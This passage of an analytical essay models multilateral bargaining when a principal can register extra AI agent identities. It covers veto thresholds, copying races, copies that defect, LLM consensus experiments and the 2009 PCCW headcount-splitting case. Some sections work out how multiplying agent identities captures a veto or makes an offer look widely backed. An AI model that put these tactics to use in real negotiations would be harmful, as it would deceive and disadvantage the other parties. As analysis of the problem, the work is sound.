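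At k = 5, A has five of nine votes and needs nobody's consent. The draw still picks a rival to propose in four rounds out of nine, and that rival can offer A just enough that A gains nothing by waiting. A's expected share v therefore satisfies v = 5/9 + (4/9)δv, which gives v = 5/(9 − 4δ). When δ is 0.9, v is 0.926. A keeps the entire pie when it proposes and accepts 0.833 when a rival does. A's expected share approaches 1 only as the parties become perfectly patient. Moving from a veto to control raises that share by about 0.04, compared with about 0.46 for the step that gave A the veto.

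| A's identities (k) | Votes needed | Can the rivals pass an offer without A? | A's share, draw by identity | A's share, draw by principal | A's share if its copies vote separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | Yes | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | Yes | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | Yes | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | No | 0.886 | 0.660 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 5 of 9 | No, and A needs none of them | 0.926 | 0.714 | 0.556 |

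All shares in the table assume that δ is 0.9. The last column uses a draw by identity.

### Votes without extra turns to propose

Giving every principal the same chance to propose eliminated A's advantage under unanimity, but it reduces that advantage much less under majority rule. In the fifth column of the table, A has a 1/5 chance to propose however many identities it has, yet its share does not fall at k = 2 or k = 3.

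The rivals' choice of partners makes up the difference. At k = 2, A now proposes in one round out of five instead of one in three. For a moment that makes A's two votes cheaper than two single votes, so the rivals start to include A more often, and they continue until the prices are equal again. Putting p = 1/5 into A's equation gives

1/3 = (1/5)(1 − δ/3) + (4/5)x(δ/3),

so x is (2 + δ)/(4δ), or 0.81 with δ at 0.9. A appears in four out of five of its rivals' coalitions, where it used to appear in half of them. At k = 3 the figure rises from 0.25 to 0.82. This needs parties who are reasonably patient. If δ were below about 0.73, even rivals who always included A could not bring a bloc of three up to 3/7.

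Snyder and colleagues describe the same mechanism in their basic model, which also gives every bloc the same chance to propose. Heavier blocs earn more mainly because proposers choose them as partners more often. They add that when payoffs are proportional to votes, a small increase in a bloc's voting weight raises its expected payoff, but a small increase in its chance of proposing does not. This is nearly the reverse of the result under unanimity, where the chance of proposing alone determined payoffs.

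Once A has a veto, the draw to propose matters again. If each principal gets one entry in the draw but votes are counted by identity, A's share at k = 4 is (4 − δ)/(20 − 17δ), or 0.660 instead of 0.886, and at k = 5 it is 1/(5 − 4δ), or 0.714. Both shares still approach 1 as δ does, so this rule reduces A's share a little, and only if delay makes a deal worth less.

### Smaller groups and stricter thresholds

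The jump comes at k = 4 because A has four rivals. In general, m single-vote rivals can pass an offer without A only if they outnumber A's identities. A gains a veto when k equals m and control when k reaches m + 1.

Small groups are therefore the most vulnerable. In a negotiation among three principals, one extra identity gives A two of the four votes when three are needed, so the other two principals can no longer pass anything without A. If δ is 0.9 and the proposer is drawn by identity, A's share rises from 0.333 to 0.846. In a group of 101 principals, A would need 99 extra identities to get a veto. Creating that many would be a real obstacle for a human organiser, but perhaps a minor one for somebody who can start agents with a script.

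Requiring a larger majority as a defence against copies can make matters worse. Suppose that an offer needs at least two thirds of the votes and that A has three identities. The threshold is now five votes out of seven, so the four rivals are one vote short without A, and A gains a veto with one fewer copy than under a simple majority. When A proposes, it must win over two rivals. When a rival proposes, it must win over A and one other rival. A's share is (3 − 1.5δ)/(7 − 5.5δ), or 0.805 when δ is 0.9.

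With three identities, A gets 0.429 of the pie under simple majority, 0.805 under a two-thirds rule and 0.429 again under unanimity. A gets the most under the two-thirds rule because a veto is worth most when nobody else has one. Under that rule only A can block a deal, and each of the others can be replaced, whereas under unanimity all five principals can block. The two-thirds rule does delay the point at which A can pass an offer alone, to eight identities out of twelve, but A already gets most of the pie with three.

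### When the rivals copy too

The rivals can also add identities, and under majority rule the results of such a race vary. Montero points out that votes of 4, 3 and 2 with five needed to win are the same game as one vote each with two needed, because any two of the three players form a majority. Three principals who bring four, three and two agents therefore expect 1/3 each, as they would with one agent each. With δ at 0.9, this holds even if every identity is equally likely to be drawn as proposer, because the principal with four identities proposes more often but the others rarely include it when they propose. Under unanimity, the same headcounts would give shares of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

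A principal that doesn't copy its agent can get a much smaller share of the pie than its share of the votes. Montero analyzes a game with votes of 3, 2, 2 and 1 in which five are needed to win. The players can be read as four principals, with A running three agents, B and C two each, and D one. A needs only B or C to make a majority, while D is needed in a minimal coalition only when B and C are both in it. If the players are very patient and propose in proportion to their votes, A gets 5/14 of the pie, B and C get 4/14 each, and D gets 1/14. D therefore gets about 7% of the pie with an eighth of the votes, compared with 25% if nobody had copied.

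B and C gain more from this than A does. B's two votes and C's two votes are each worth slightly more than a quarter of the pie, while A's three are worth slightly less than three eighths, because both A and D need B or C to form a majority. An extra identity is valuable when it completes a majority that could not form before, so a principal who adds votes without checking for this may be wasting them.

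Data from legislatures suggest how often such irregularities occur. Montero applied the condition for proportional payoffs to data on coalition governments in 14 countries from 1946 to 2001 and found that it held in 69% of the 378 cases. The share was 100% in Australia and 28% in Italy. These results are the model's predictions for real distributions of votes, not measurements of what parties received, but they are a reason not to assume that each extra vote adds the same amount to a party's payoff.

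### Deals that come undone

Majority bargaining is unstable even without copying. In any division of the pie among five principals, at least one has a positive share. Redistributing that share among the other four makes all four better off, and four votes are more than enough to pass the change. The new division can be overturned in the same way. The core, the set of divisions that no winning coalition could improve on for all its members, is therefore empty. The Baron–Ferejohn model still gives a definite prediction because its procedure limits who can propose what and ends the game as soon as an offer passes.

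Copying lets an outsider undo a deal even if nobody inside it changes sides. Suppose all five principals have one identity each, δ is 0.9 and the draw picks B to propose. B offers 0.18 each to C and D, keeps 0.64, and leaves A and E with nothing. B, C and D intend to vote for the deal, and three votes out of five would pass it.

Before the vote, A registers a second agent. There are now six identities, and an offer needs four votes. B, C and D vote yes, as they promised, but the deal fails by one vote. In the next round A can expect 1/3 of the pie and everyone else 1/6 each, which are worth 0.30 and 0.15 after the delay. Compared with the failed deal, A gains 0.30 by adding the agent and E gains 0.15, while B loses 0.49 and C and D lose 0.03 each. The gains total 0.10 less than the losses because of the delay.

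B could have protected itself by buying E's vote as well for another 0.18. Four votes are a majority in a group of six or seven, so B's offer would still pass if A added a second and third identity, but not if A added a fourth. Whether the extra 0.18 is worth spending depends on how many agents A can register between the offer and the vote, which B may have no way of knowing.

Suppose instead that B, C and D form a firm alliance and look for the easiest way to restore their majority as A keeps adding identities.

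- With A at one identity, the alliance has three votes of five and needs no help.
- With A at two, the alliance is one vote short. E's vote costs 0.15 at the model's prices, and A's bloc costs 0.30, so E is the natural partner.
- With A at three, E is still enough and now costs 0.129, while A's bloc costs 0.386.
- With A at four, the alliance is two votes short and E can supply only one. It must buy A, which will not accept less than 0.797.
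- With A at five, A can pass its own division whenever it proposes and does not need the alliance at all.

E is useless to the alliance at first, becomes the partner who will join for the least once A copies itself, and is useless again when A has four identities. A negotiator who chose partners in the first round would therefore have had to revise the list twice.

Once A has four or more identities, it has a veto and the instability ends. There is then exactly one division that no majority can improve on, and it gives A the whole pie and the others nothing. Any other division leaves something with a rival, and A can always find a different rival who will help take it. When A has only two or three identities, copying upsets agreements and leaves the core empty.

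### Copies that vote for themselves

These results assume that A's copies all care about A's total. If each copy instead wants the largest share for itself, every identity in the model is an equal single voter and expects 1/(k + 4). A's agents together still get k/(k + 4), the figure in the last column of the table.

With two or three identities, cooperation adds nothing, as under unanimity. At k = 4 the bloc gets 0.886 and the separate copies get 0.500, so most of the gain from the fourth identity depends on whether the copies vote as a bloc.

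One copy that doesn't cooperate with the others is enough to eliminate this gain. Suppose that A has four identities and one of them, perhaps because of a vague instruction, accepts any offer that gives it a decent share for itself. Passing an offer takes five votes, which the four rivals now have with that copy's help, so A's other three agents can no longer veto it. Every vote is again worth the same, whoever holds it, and A's total falls to 1/2, including the uncooperative copy's share. A would have got the same total if none of the copies had cooperated. The same thing happens with five identities, where one uncooperative copy lowers A's total from 0.926 to 0.556.

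A can guard against this by adding copies. If A has six identities and five stay loyal, a majority takes six of the ten votes. The rivals and the stray copy have only five, so the loyal agents keep a veto, and their share is 0.891. How often real copies stray is an empirical question, but an operator who can add agents freely doesn't need all of them to stay loyal.

This suggests a tactic for the rivals that is not available under unanimity. They could look for an agent in A's bloc that will bargain on its own account and offer it about 0.11, the share it would accept as a single voter among eight. Under the stationary model, this is far less than the 0.797 that the whole bloc would demand. However, A would have good reason to write instructions that prevent such a deal.

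### When more than one outcome is possible

The shares in the table are unique for each k because every winning coalition divides the same pie. In many agreements, though, the size of the pie depends on who takes part. In a joint project, for example, an extra agent may contribute to the work or get in the way.

Evdokimov (2026) shows in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* that in such cases the same game can have several stationary equilibria with different payoffs. In one of his examples, three players have equal chances to propose, δ is 0.9, and any two or more players can form a coalition. Players 2 and 3 together produce a pie of 1, but any coalition that includes player 1 produces only 0.4.

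The same players, votes and pies can produce three different equilibria. In one, player 1 passes whenever the draw picks it. Players 2 and 3 then expect a lot from waiting, so neither accepts less than 3/7, or about 0.43. Since player 1 can offer at most 0.4, passing is its best choice. In another, player 1 always makes an offer. This makes waiting less attractive to the other two, who then accept 6/17, or about 0.35, which player 1 can offer. In the third, which lies between these two, player 1 passes two thirds of the time.

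Passing delays agreement and so reinforces the expectations that cause it, but several equilibria can exist even without passing. Evdokimov gives another example with three equilibria, although all of them lead to immediate agreement and adding a player always increases the pie. Player 1's expected payoff is 1.5, 2 or about 2.2 out of a largest possible pie of 5, depending on whether the other two players usually invite everybody or prefer to act alone.

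He also proves that the payoffs are unique if agreement is always immediate and the pie satisfies gross substitutes. Roughly, this means the players can replace one another, so losing one does not make the others less useful. Interchangeable agents with diminishing returns meet this condition. Agents whose jobs depend on one another may not, and in his second example the pie doubles from 2.5 to 5 when the third player joins the other two. For a project of that kind, the formulas for A's share are no longer reliable, because A's gain from another identity may depend on which equilibrium the parties expect before A registers it and on whether the new identity changes that expectation.

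## Why copying can make agreement harder or easier

In nearly all the calculations so far, the parties settle at once, and copying changes only who gets what. Real talks can also collapse, drag on, or use up so much of the gains that little is left to divide. Copying could contribute to all of these, but it could also speed talks up, since ten agents that want the same thing have nothing to negotiate with one another.

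### A race to copy

Suppose that shares follow identities, as they do under unanimity when nobody has a fallback. Each identity, including a principal's first, costs a fraction c of the pie, and all n principals can register as many as they like before the talks begin. A principal with k identities, facing R identities that belong to others, ends up with k/(k + R) − ck. One more identity raises its share by about R/(k + R)², so it keeps adding them until that gain falls to c. If everyone does the same, R is (n − 1)k, and each principal registers

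k = (n − 1)/(n²c).

With five principals and a registration cost of c = 0.001 of the pie per identity, each principal registers 160 identities. Together they register 800 and spend 0.8 of the pie on them. Each still gets one fifth of the pie, as it would if they had all registered one identity, but spends 0.16 of that 0.20 on registration. A principal that cut back to one identity while the others kept their 640 would do worse, because its share would fall below 0.002.

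Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who studied contenders that spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón derives the same formula for the basic case. He also describes a result he obtained with Matthias Dahm, that a general class of these contests is the Nash bargaining solution with the parties' efforts as their weights. Under unanimity, identities already act as such weights.

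Making copies cheaper does not reduce the waste. At c = 0.0001, each principal registers 1,600 identities instead of 160, and together they still spend 80% of the pie. The race does not start if an identity costs more than 0.133, the amount that a second identity adds to A's share. Once it starts, the waste is (n − 1)/n of the pie, where n is the number of principals, so it is half with two principals and 95% with twenty. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* attributes to Posner the stronger claim that contenders spend the full value of the prize. In the copying race, spending only approaches that level as the number of principals grows.

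The division changes much more when one party has cheaper computing than its rivals. If A pays 0.0005 per identity and its rivals pay 0.001, A registers about 494 identities and each rival about 99. A then gets 0.556 of the pie and keeps 0.309 after costs, while each rival keeps about 0.012.

The waste also depends on how long a registration lasts. Quérou and Soubeyran (2010), in *On the (in-)efficiency of unanimity in multilateral bargaining with endogenous recognition*, let players make a costly effort once, at the start, to raise their chance of proposing in every later round. Under unanimity, if the players are equally patient, each one's share of the pie equals its share of the total effort, which is the Tullock contest again. Yildirim (2007), in *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition*, has the players compete afresh before each round. This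 would correspond to registrations that lapse whenever an offer fails. Winning the draw is then worth only the proposer's premium for that round, so nobody spends as much on it. For identical players under unanimity, Yildirim's formula gives a total waste of

(n − 1)(1 − δ)/[1 + (n − 1)(1 − δ)],

which is 29% of the pie for five players with δ at 0.9. The comparison can go the other way when the players differ. Yildirim (2010), in *Distribution of surplus in sequential bargaining with endogenous recognition*, finds that a single contest at the start costs more in total only if enough bargainers actively take part in it.

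In both models, players can use effort to improve their chances of proposing, but not to gain votes. Under this restriction, Yildirim finds that unanimity wastes the least when players are identical. A proposer that needs fewer partners keeps more, so players put more effort into becoming the proposer. In the same five-player example, requiring three votes instead of all five raises the waste from 29% to 69%. According to Quérou and Soubeyran, this difference disappears when identical players compete only once, if an equilibrium exists.

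Copies also bring votes, which makes the race unstable under majority rule. Suppose five principals have 160 identities each. If A gives up 60, any three principals still form a majority, so A's expected share remains 1/5 and it saves 0.06. If A instead increases its identities to 640, the other four cannot pass anything without it. With δ at 0.9, A's share rises to 0.886, and after paying 0.64 for its identities it keeps 0.246, compared with 0.04 before. Each principal therefore has a reason to cut back and a stronger reason to try for a veto, so it is hard to say how many identities anyone would end up with.

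A race might also discourage people from creating a surplus. Ali (2015) considers an all-pay auction for the right to propose, in which every bidder pays whether or not it wins. Players no longer wait for the surplus to grow, even under unanimity, and if the surplus depends on their own investments, nobody invests. People might stay away from the talks for a similar reason. Suppose each of the five principals can get 0.17 without a deal, so the surplus is 0.15. Without copying, each gains 0.03 from agreeing. A race over the surplus leaves each only 0.006, so if preparing for the talks costs 0.01, none has a reason to come.

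### Useful copies and limits on the race

One reply is that copies may do work that makes the pie larger, as well as adding to the head count. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* argues that, if prices stay the same, running twice as many copies of a model can double what they produce. Spending 80% of the pie on agents would be less alarming if they produced something in return.

In the contest model, however, work that covers only part of an identity's cost does not help the principals. Corchón includes a version in which the prize grows with the contenders' total effort. Suppose each identity adds 0.0005 to the pie but still costs 0.001. Each principal recovers its own identities' contribution when the pie is divided, so it behaves as if an identity cost only 0.0005 and registers 320 identities. The 1,600 identities add 0.8 to the pie and cost 1.6, which leaves the principals with a total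 of 0.2, the same as when the copies did nothing.

An owner would run copies that produce more than they cost even if the copies had no votes. Their usefulness is therefore a reason to let A use as many agents as it likes, but a much weaker reason to admit each of them as a party.

A cap is more promising. If no principal may register more than ten identities, all five will register ten, and the total cost falls from 80% of the pie to 5%. However, *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) discusses Che and Gale's finding that a cap may increase total spending when two lobbyists compete in an all-pay auction. It shows that this cannot happen in a lottery, where more spending only improves the odds. Dividing the pie by headcount works like the lottery. Competing for a majority is closer to the auction because having one identity too few may be worth almost nothing, so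 Fang's result may not extend to majority rule. Under either rule, enforcing a cap requires knowing which identities belong to the same principal.

Organisers could also make each additional identity count for less. If bargaining power grew with the square root of a principal's headcount, the five principals would register 80 identities each and together waste 40% of the pie. That is half of what they would waste otherwise, though they would still compete by adding identities.

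### More chances to refuse

When agreement must be unanimous, any identity can block the deal, deliberately or by mistake. If each of N identities independently refuses an acceptable offer 1% of the time, the offer passes with probability 0.99^N. That is 95% for five identities, 37% for 100, and about 0.03% for the 800 in the copying race.

If the parties can vote again after a failure, each failure delays agreement. A hundred identities need 2.7 attempts on average to agree, and with a discount factor δ of 0.9, the delay reduces the pie's value by about 15%. Eight hundred would need about 3,100 attempts, and very little of the value would be left by then.

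Unexpected rejections are much less of a problem under majority rule than under unanimity, because the proposer can pay for more votes than it needs. With 100 identities and 51 votes needed, an offer that pays exactly 50 others passes only 61% of the time. Paying three more raises the chance above 99%.

Experiments with language models support part of this argument. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preference among the numbers, so they had nothing to bargain over. In each round they proposed a number, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all of them held the same number, which some agent must have started with. Even without saboteurs, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The rate was 46.6% with four agents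 and 33.3% with sixteen, and most failures were timeouts.

The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen, a much smaller decline than independent failures would produce. If each agent had its own separate chance of spoiling the outcome, sixteen agents would succeed only 4.7% of the time. The agents were instances of the same model with similar prompts, and they could see one another's proposals, so their errors could easily have been correlated. The percentages combine results from two Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so newer models may well do better.

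The larger model's success rate also dropped, from 75.4% to 59.1%, when the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. In bargaining, suspicion that some parties are copies might do similar harm, even if everybody has entered only once. This is a guess, since Berdoz and colleagues did not test it.

Better procedures could prevent some of these failures. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) runs a similar game and adds filters, taken from the older theory of distributed computing, that limit how far extreme messages can shift an agent's answer. When every agent can communicate with every other, the filters restore agreement in cases where prompting alone fails. The theory guarantees that agreement is achievable when N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the number of agents and B is the number that may behave arbitrarily. Suppose A is the only troublemaker among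 five principals. If each has one identity, there are five agents and the condition requires only four. If A adds a second identity, there are six agents but the condition requires seven, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### A bloc can refuse as one

The calculation with 100 identities assumes that each one decides separately. If A controls 96 of them and they all follow one decision about the offer, there are only five separate decisions. With a 1% chance of refusal in each, the deal again passes about 95% of the time.

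This depends on A's copies delivering the vote that A wants. If each of the 96 fails 0.1% of the time, perhaps because it times out or misreads the final text, the chance of agreement drops from 95% to 86%. A could avoid most of these failures by having a single program cast all 96 votes, though the copies would then only add to the head count.

Language-model agents can also make the opposite mistake and agree too easily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies records of agents working together and finds 2,677 in which the group's decision process failed. In 1,913 of these, the agents agreed too early, often because they treated others' agreement as evidence. Such agents would refuse less often than the independent model predicts, but they might also accept a bad deal. A's copies could exploit this by all endorsing the same offer, making it look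 widely supported.

Some refusals are deliberate. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) find that responders are more willing to accept a given share under majority rule than under unanimity. Over a wide range of conditions, a proposer secures immediate agreement under majority rule, but under unanimity prefers an offer that may fail. Adding real parties with separate interests to a negotiation that requires unanimity therefore creates a problem that better software would not fix.

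*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models players who each announce a minimum share before the vote. Each announcement binds the player with a fixed probability. Under unanimity there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if there are few enough players and announcements are sufficiently likely to bind. If A's copies act as a bloc, they do not add players with separate interests, but they could make A's announcement more likely to bind. For example, if three copies announce the same minimum and each announcement has an independent 50% chance of binding, at least one will bind 87.5% of the time. One agent would be enough if its announcement were certain to bind, but extra copies may help when it is not. It is unclear whether this would make agreement harder, since a high chance of binding is also one of the conditions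 for an efficient outcome.

### When the headcount ignores what conflict would bring

A division can also fail because someone would do better by fighting it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes two states that dispute a territory. State A holds a share q of the territory and would win all of it in a war with probability p. A expects the war to destroy a fraction d of the territory's value, so it is dissatisfied with the division if p(1 − d) is greater than q. The same comparison applies to a business consortium if "war" means a lawsuit, a price war or the break-up of a joint project.

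Suppose each of the five principals would have an equal chance of winning such a conflict, and it would destroy 15% of the pie. Each can then expect 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 from fighting, so, as before, the others will leave A at most 0.32. If the rules divide the whole pie by headcount, A's second identity raises its share to 1/3 and cuts each rival's to 0.167, so all four rivals would rather fight.

The more conflict would destroy, the more copying the rivals tolerate. They accept up to three identities for A if conflict destroys 30% of the pie, and up to six if it destroys half. A headcount rule is therefore most fragile when the parties could do almost as well without an agreement.

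When A has two identities, the rule gives it only 0.0133 more than the others would tolerate. A would get 0.17 in a conflict, so it would rather give back 0.02 and keep 0.313. In Powell's model, too, when both sides know what a war would bring, the satisfied state always prefers to concede enough to avoid it, because the two can share what the war would have destroyed. Ordinary bargaining under unanimity already avoids the problem because it divides only the surplus by headcount.

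Agreement therefore breaks down only if the parties cannot adjust the rule or make side payments. An inflexible headcount rule resembles a dispute over something the parties cannot divide suitably. Powell argues that even in such disputes there are settlements that every side prefers to fighting, and that the difficulty is making the sides keep to them. If A gets its third of the pie first and is supposed to return 0.02 afterwards, the rivals must believe it will.

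This example also assumes that A's copies don't affect the conflict. If they can write software, prepare lawsuits or run a competing business, copying may increase what A would get by fighting. The headcount would then be closer to the balance of power, and the rivals might have to accept a smaller share. The rivals would also have more reason to worry about copies that A could add later.

### Promises that depend on future headcounts

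In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight when, under very broad conditions, a settlement exists that both would prefer to a costly war. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to the settlement. Powell finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. If power is about to shift far and fast, the rising side cannot credibly promise not to use its future advantage, so the declining side may fight while it is still strong.

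A party that can copy itself later has the same difficulty. Suppose the five principals divide a pie of size 1 every year. Conflict today would settle the matter permanently and give each 0.17 a year, so they would all prefer an agreement that gives each 0.20. But they decide by simple majority, membership remains open, and nobody can withdraw pooled assets. Next year A can register three more agents, which will give it a veto and leave each rival expecting only about 0.029 a year, as in the earlier calculation.

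A might try to compensate its rivals in advance, but the most it can offer this year is its whole share, which would leave each rival with 0.25. If all future years together are worth D times as much as this one, accepting is worth 0.25 + 0.029D to a rival, and conflict is worth 0.17 + 0.17D. Conflict is therefore better for the rival whenever D is greater than about 0.57. If the parties discount each year by a factor of 0.9, D is 9, and a rival gets 0.51 from accepting but 1.70 from conflict.

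A would also lose from this conflict, getting 1.70 instead of the 2.00 that a lasting equal division is worth. A may sincerely intend to keep the bargain, but the others know that next year it will be able to raise its share from 0.20 to 0.886 by starting three programs. They could act first by refusing to join, expelling A, or registering agents of their own.

An advantage from moving first can make a cautious party aggressive. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's point that such an advantage works like a large, rapid shift in power, because a state that holds back lets its opponent take the advantage. If the first principal to register three extra agents gets a veto before the others can respond, B has a reason to register them even if it would have been content with 0.20.

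Powell also describes cases in which a state may prefer to fight because maintaining enough forces to deter a challenge to the present division costs more in the long run than trying to remove the threat. The copying race is similar. If the whole pie is divided by headcount and registrations must be renewed every year, each principal keeps only 0.04 a year. It would do better in a conflict that gives it 0.17 a year, even though nobody has broken a promise.

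More information would not necessarily solve the problem. Powell argues that uncertainty poorly explains some conflicts, in which the sides become more willing to fight as they learn more about each other. An audit showing that A can start a thousand agents within an hour would remove some uncertainty but also confirm the others' fears.

A's rivals have reason to give up on a deal only if the possible loss is large and refusing later would be worse than refusing now. If copying could reduce a rival's share only to 0.16 a year, A's offer of this year's pie would be enough unless future years were worth more than eight times as much as this one. Under unanimity, a rival that keeps its 0.17 fallback can always reject A's later demands, so it has no reason to fight today over A's ability to register more agents. The danger comes from majority rule, from assets that a party cannot withdraw, and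 from copies that strengthen A outside the negotiation. Fixing the list of parties before the talks would prevent a sudden change in the votes, but it would not stop A from growing stronger elsewhere.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. Registering agents in a consortium is a much smaller matter, but the difficulty is the same because a party expects to become much stronger soon and has no way to bind itself before then.

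### Many agents with few interests

Copying may make agreement easier by reducing the costs of coordination. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) considers copies of an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the work people do. Dai argues that copies all serving one person could run much larger parts of the economy than companies do today, because they would avoid many of the costs of getting employees to work together. It is enough for the copies to all try to do what the same person wants, and they do not need explicit goals written as a mathematical function.

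*What fully automated firms will look like* describes a firm of copies that would look from outside like a single intelligence, because each copy could pass on everything it knows without losing detail. *AGIs as collectives* also predicts strong incentives to run many copies and let them share what they learn. On these accounts, a hundred agents working for five principals would have five sets of interests to reconcile, which means ten pairs of parties instead of 4,950.

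Copies could also save time. If five principals send one agent each and want every pair to meet privately, they need five rounds, because only two meetings can happen at once. With four copies each, all ten meetings can happen in one round. A human delegation could divide the work the same way, but copies with identical instructions need no briefing.

Copies of an agent can make conflicting promises even when they have identical instructions. Suppose A is willing to give up a final 0.05 of the pie to secure a deal. If the copy talking to B and the copy talking to C both offer it, A will have promised 0.10. The copies need either separate limits on what each may offer or a shared record of concessions that is kept up to date while several meetings are going on at once.

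The copies' knowledge may also drift apart. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* suggests that AI minds could split, merge and share what they have learned by copying model weights, without needing contracts. One response to this argument is that it might no longer work once AI systems learn continually from their own experience. After a week with C, a copy may know things that the copy negotiating with B does not, and combining their knowledge could be harder than copying a file. Short negotiations would avoid most of this problem.

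On Dai's argument, copying could also make agreement easier by reducing the number of principals. If large firms of copies take over their competitors, there may be three parties bargaining instead of five. If each refuses 1% of the time, an offer would pass 97% of the time instead of 95%. But the improvement is small, and the firms that disappeared have not agreed to anything. A similar objection applies to majority rule, where A's fourth identity ends the instability by giving A nearly everything.

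### What decides between the two views

The arguments for copying concern the work that copies do, while most of the arguments against it concern copies that count as separate parties. If party A has four copies negotiate at once under a single identity, it gets the faster meetings and the shared record, but its vote and its chance to propose stay the same. The most important condition is therefore whether an extra copy brings an extra claim on the pie. If it does not, there is no reward for registering more agents and no new identity that might refuse an agreement.

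If copies do bring claims, agreement also depends on whether the list of parties can still change. Suppose each of the five principals has twenty identities and nobody can add another. Each principal expects one fifth of the pie, and if each bloc votes as one, an acceptable offer still passes 95% of the time, so the large headcount does little harm. If the list is open, A can register a twenty-first agent, the others have a reason to respond, and the race to add agents begins again. An open list also gives each principal a reason to doubt that the current division will last.

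Whether copies vote as blocs matters most under unanimity. A hundred separate decisions are much more likely than five to produce at least one refusal, although the experiments suggest that the failures of similar agents are far from independent. Under majority rule, a proposer can cover stray refusals with a few spare votes, so the greater danger is that a bloc could take control.

Finally, the division has to give every principal at least what it could get by walking away, both now and after any copying the rules still allow. The parties can then tolerate a good deal of unfairness in the headcount, because each still gains from the deal. If any principal would do better by walking away, faster communication among the agents will not help, and may only let the principals discover sooner that they would rather fight.

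## Recorded cases of inflated headcounts

Company takeovers are the closest documented test of these calculations. Some company laws require a count of shareholders as well as shares, and anyone with spare shares can create new shareholders by giving a few away. The extra shareholders in these cases were people, not programs, but court rulings and official announcements record how many there were, roughly what they cost and what difference they made.

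### Two majorities for one takeover

All the cases involve a scheme of arrangement, a procedure that lets a company make a deal binding on all its shareholders, including those who voted against it. A court calls a meeting of the shareholders whose shares the bidder wants. The scheme needs the support of shareholders holding at least 75% of the shares voted, and of more than half the shareholders who vote, however many shares each holds. If it wins both majorities, the court decides whether to approve it.

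In *Whither Headcount Test in Scheme Privatisations of Hong Kong-listed Companies?*, the law lecturer Daniel Lam writes that bidders like this procedure because its threshold is lower. A bidder who makes an ordinary offer to each shareholder must acquire 90% of the outside shares before it can force the remaining owners to sell, while 75% is enough with a scheme. Owners who think the price is too low can therefore still lose their shares, and the headcount test gives the smaller ones a way to resist.

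The headcount test, later used in takeovers, comes from a procedure for insolvent companies, according to the Hong Kong Government's 2009 consultation paper *"Headcount" Test for Approving a Scheme of Compromise or Arrangement*. There it presumably stopped a few large creditors from deciding everything. Lawmakers extended the procedure to shareholders in 1900 and left the test unchanged. *The Flawed Headcount Requirement on Schemes of Arrangement* (2014), by the law firm White & Case, gives the example of 51 shareholders with one share each and 49 with ten each. The 49 own about 91% of the shares and the 51 are a majority by number, so either group can block a scheme but neither can pass one alone.

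If a shareholder gives one share to each of ten friends, the number of shares stays the same, so the transfer is only splitting under the 75% test. It works like copying under the headcount test, because ten more people can vote. Only the bidder makes offers, so the friends get no turn to propose, and these cases therefore show the value of extra votes alone.

### PCCW, 2009

In late 2008, two companies that together owned 47.72% of PCCW, Hong Kong's leading telecommunications provider, offered HK$4.20 a share for the rest. A shareholder meeting on 30 December was adjourned, and the bidders raised the offer to HK$4.50. Many small shareholders still objected. Daniel Lam reports that the new price was far below the historical share price, and that after the deal the buyers' side would receive a special dividend of at least HK$18.1 billion, more than the takeover's expected cost of HK$15.9 billion.

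On 5 January 2009, a regional director at the insurer Fortis bought 500,000 PCCW shares. He withdrew them in 500 lots of 1,000 from Hong Kong's central clearing system, which registers everyone's shares in the name of a single nominee. Five team heads then passed the lots to insurance agents. At the second meeting, on 4 February, 494 of the 500 lots supported the takeover. Webb-site's *PCCW* (2009) reconstructs these events from the first court ruling. Webb-site opposed the deal and campaigned against the headcount test, but it quotes the ruling's figures at length.

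The director said the shares were a bonus for his subordinates. But his secretary had obtained 500 to 600 proxy forms from the secretary of one bidder's deputy chairman. A proxy form lets someone else cast a shareholder's vote. Brokers had also handed out shares. The first judge found that the owner of two securities firms had arranged for 150 people to acquire one lot each, and that the managing director of a third firm had arranged for 175 others to hold shares subject to a buy-back offer.

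The ruling divides the votes by the date on which each shareholder joined the register:

| Joined the register | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before 30 October 2008 | 116 | 829 |
| After 30 October 2008 | 1,288 | 30 |
| Total | 1,404 | 859 |

Of the shares voted, 82.83% were also in favor of the scheme, so it passed both tests. The 500,000 insurance shares made up 0.03% of the shares voted but accounted for 22% of the votes in the headcount.

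Neither the insurance lots nor the brokers' lots decided the result alone. Without the 494 insurance votes, the scheme would still have passed by 910 to 859. Assuming that the 325 people recruited through the brokers all voted in favour, it would have passed without them by 1,079 to 859, but failed without both groups by 585 to 859. As in the majority-rule model, the value of an extra vote depended on how many others had already been added.

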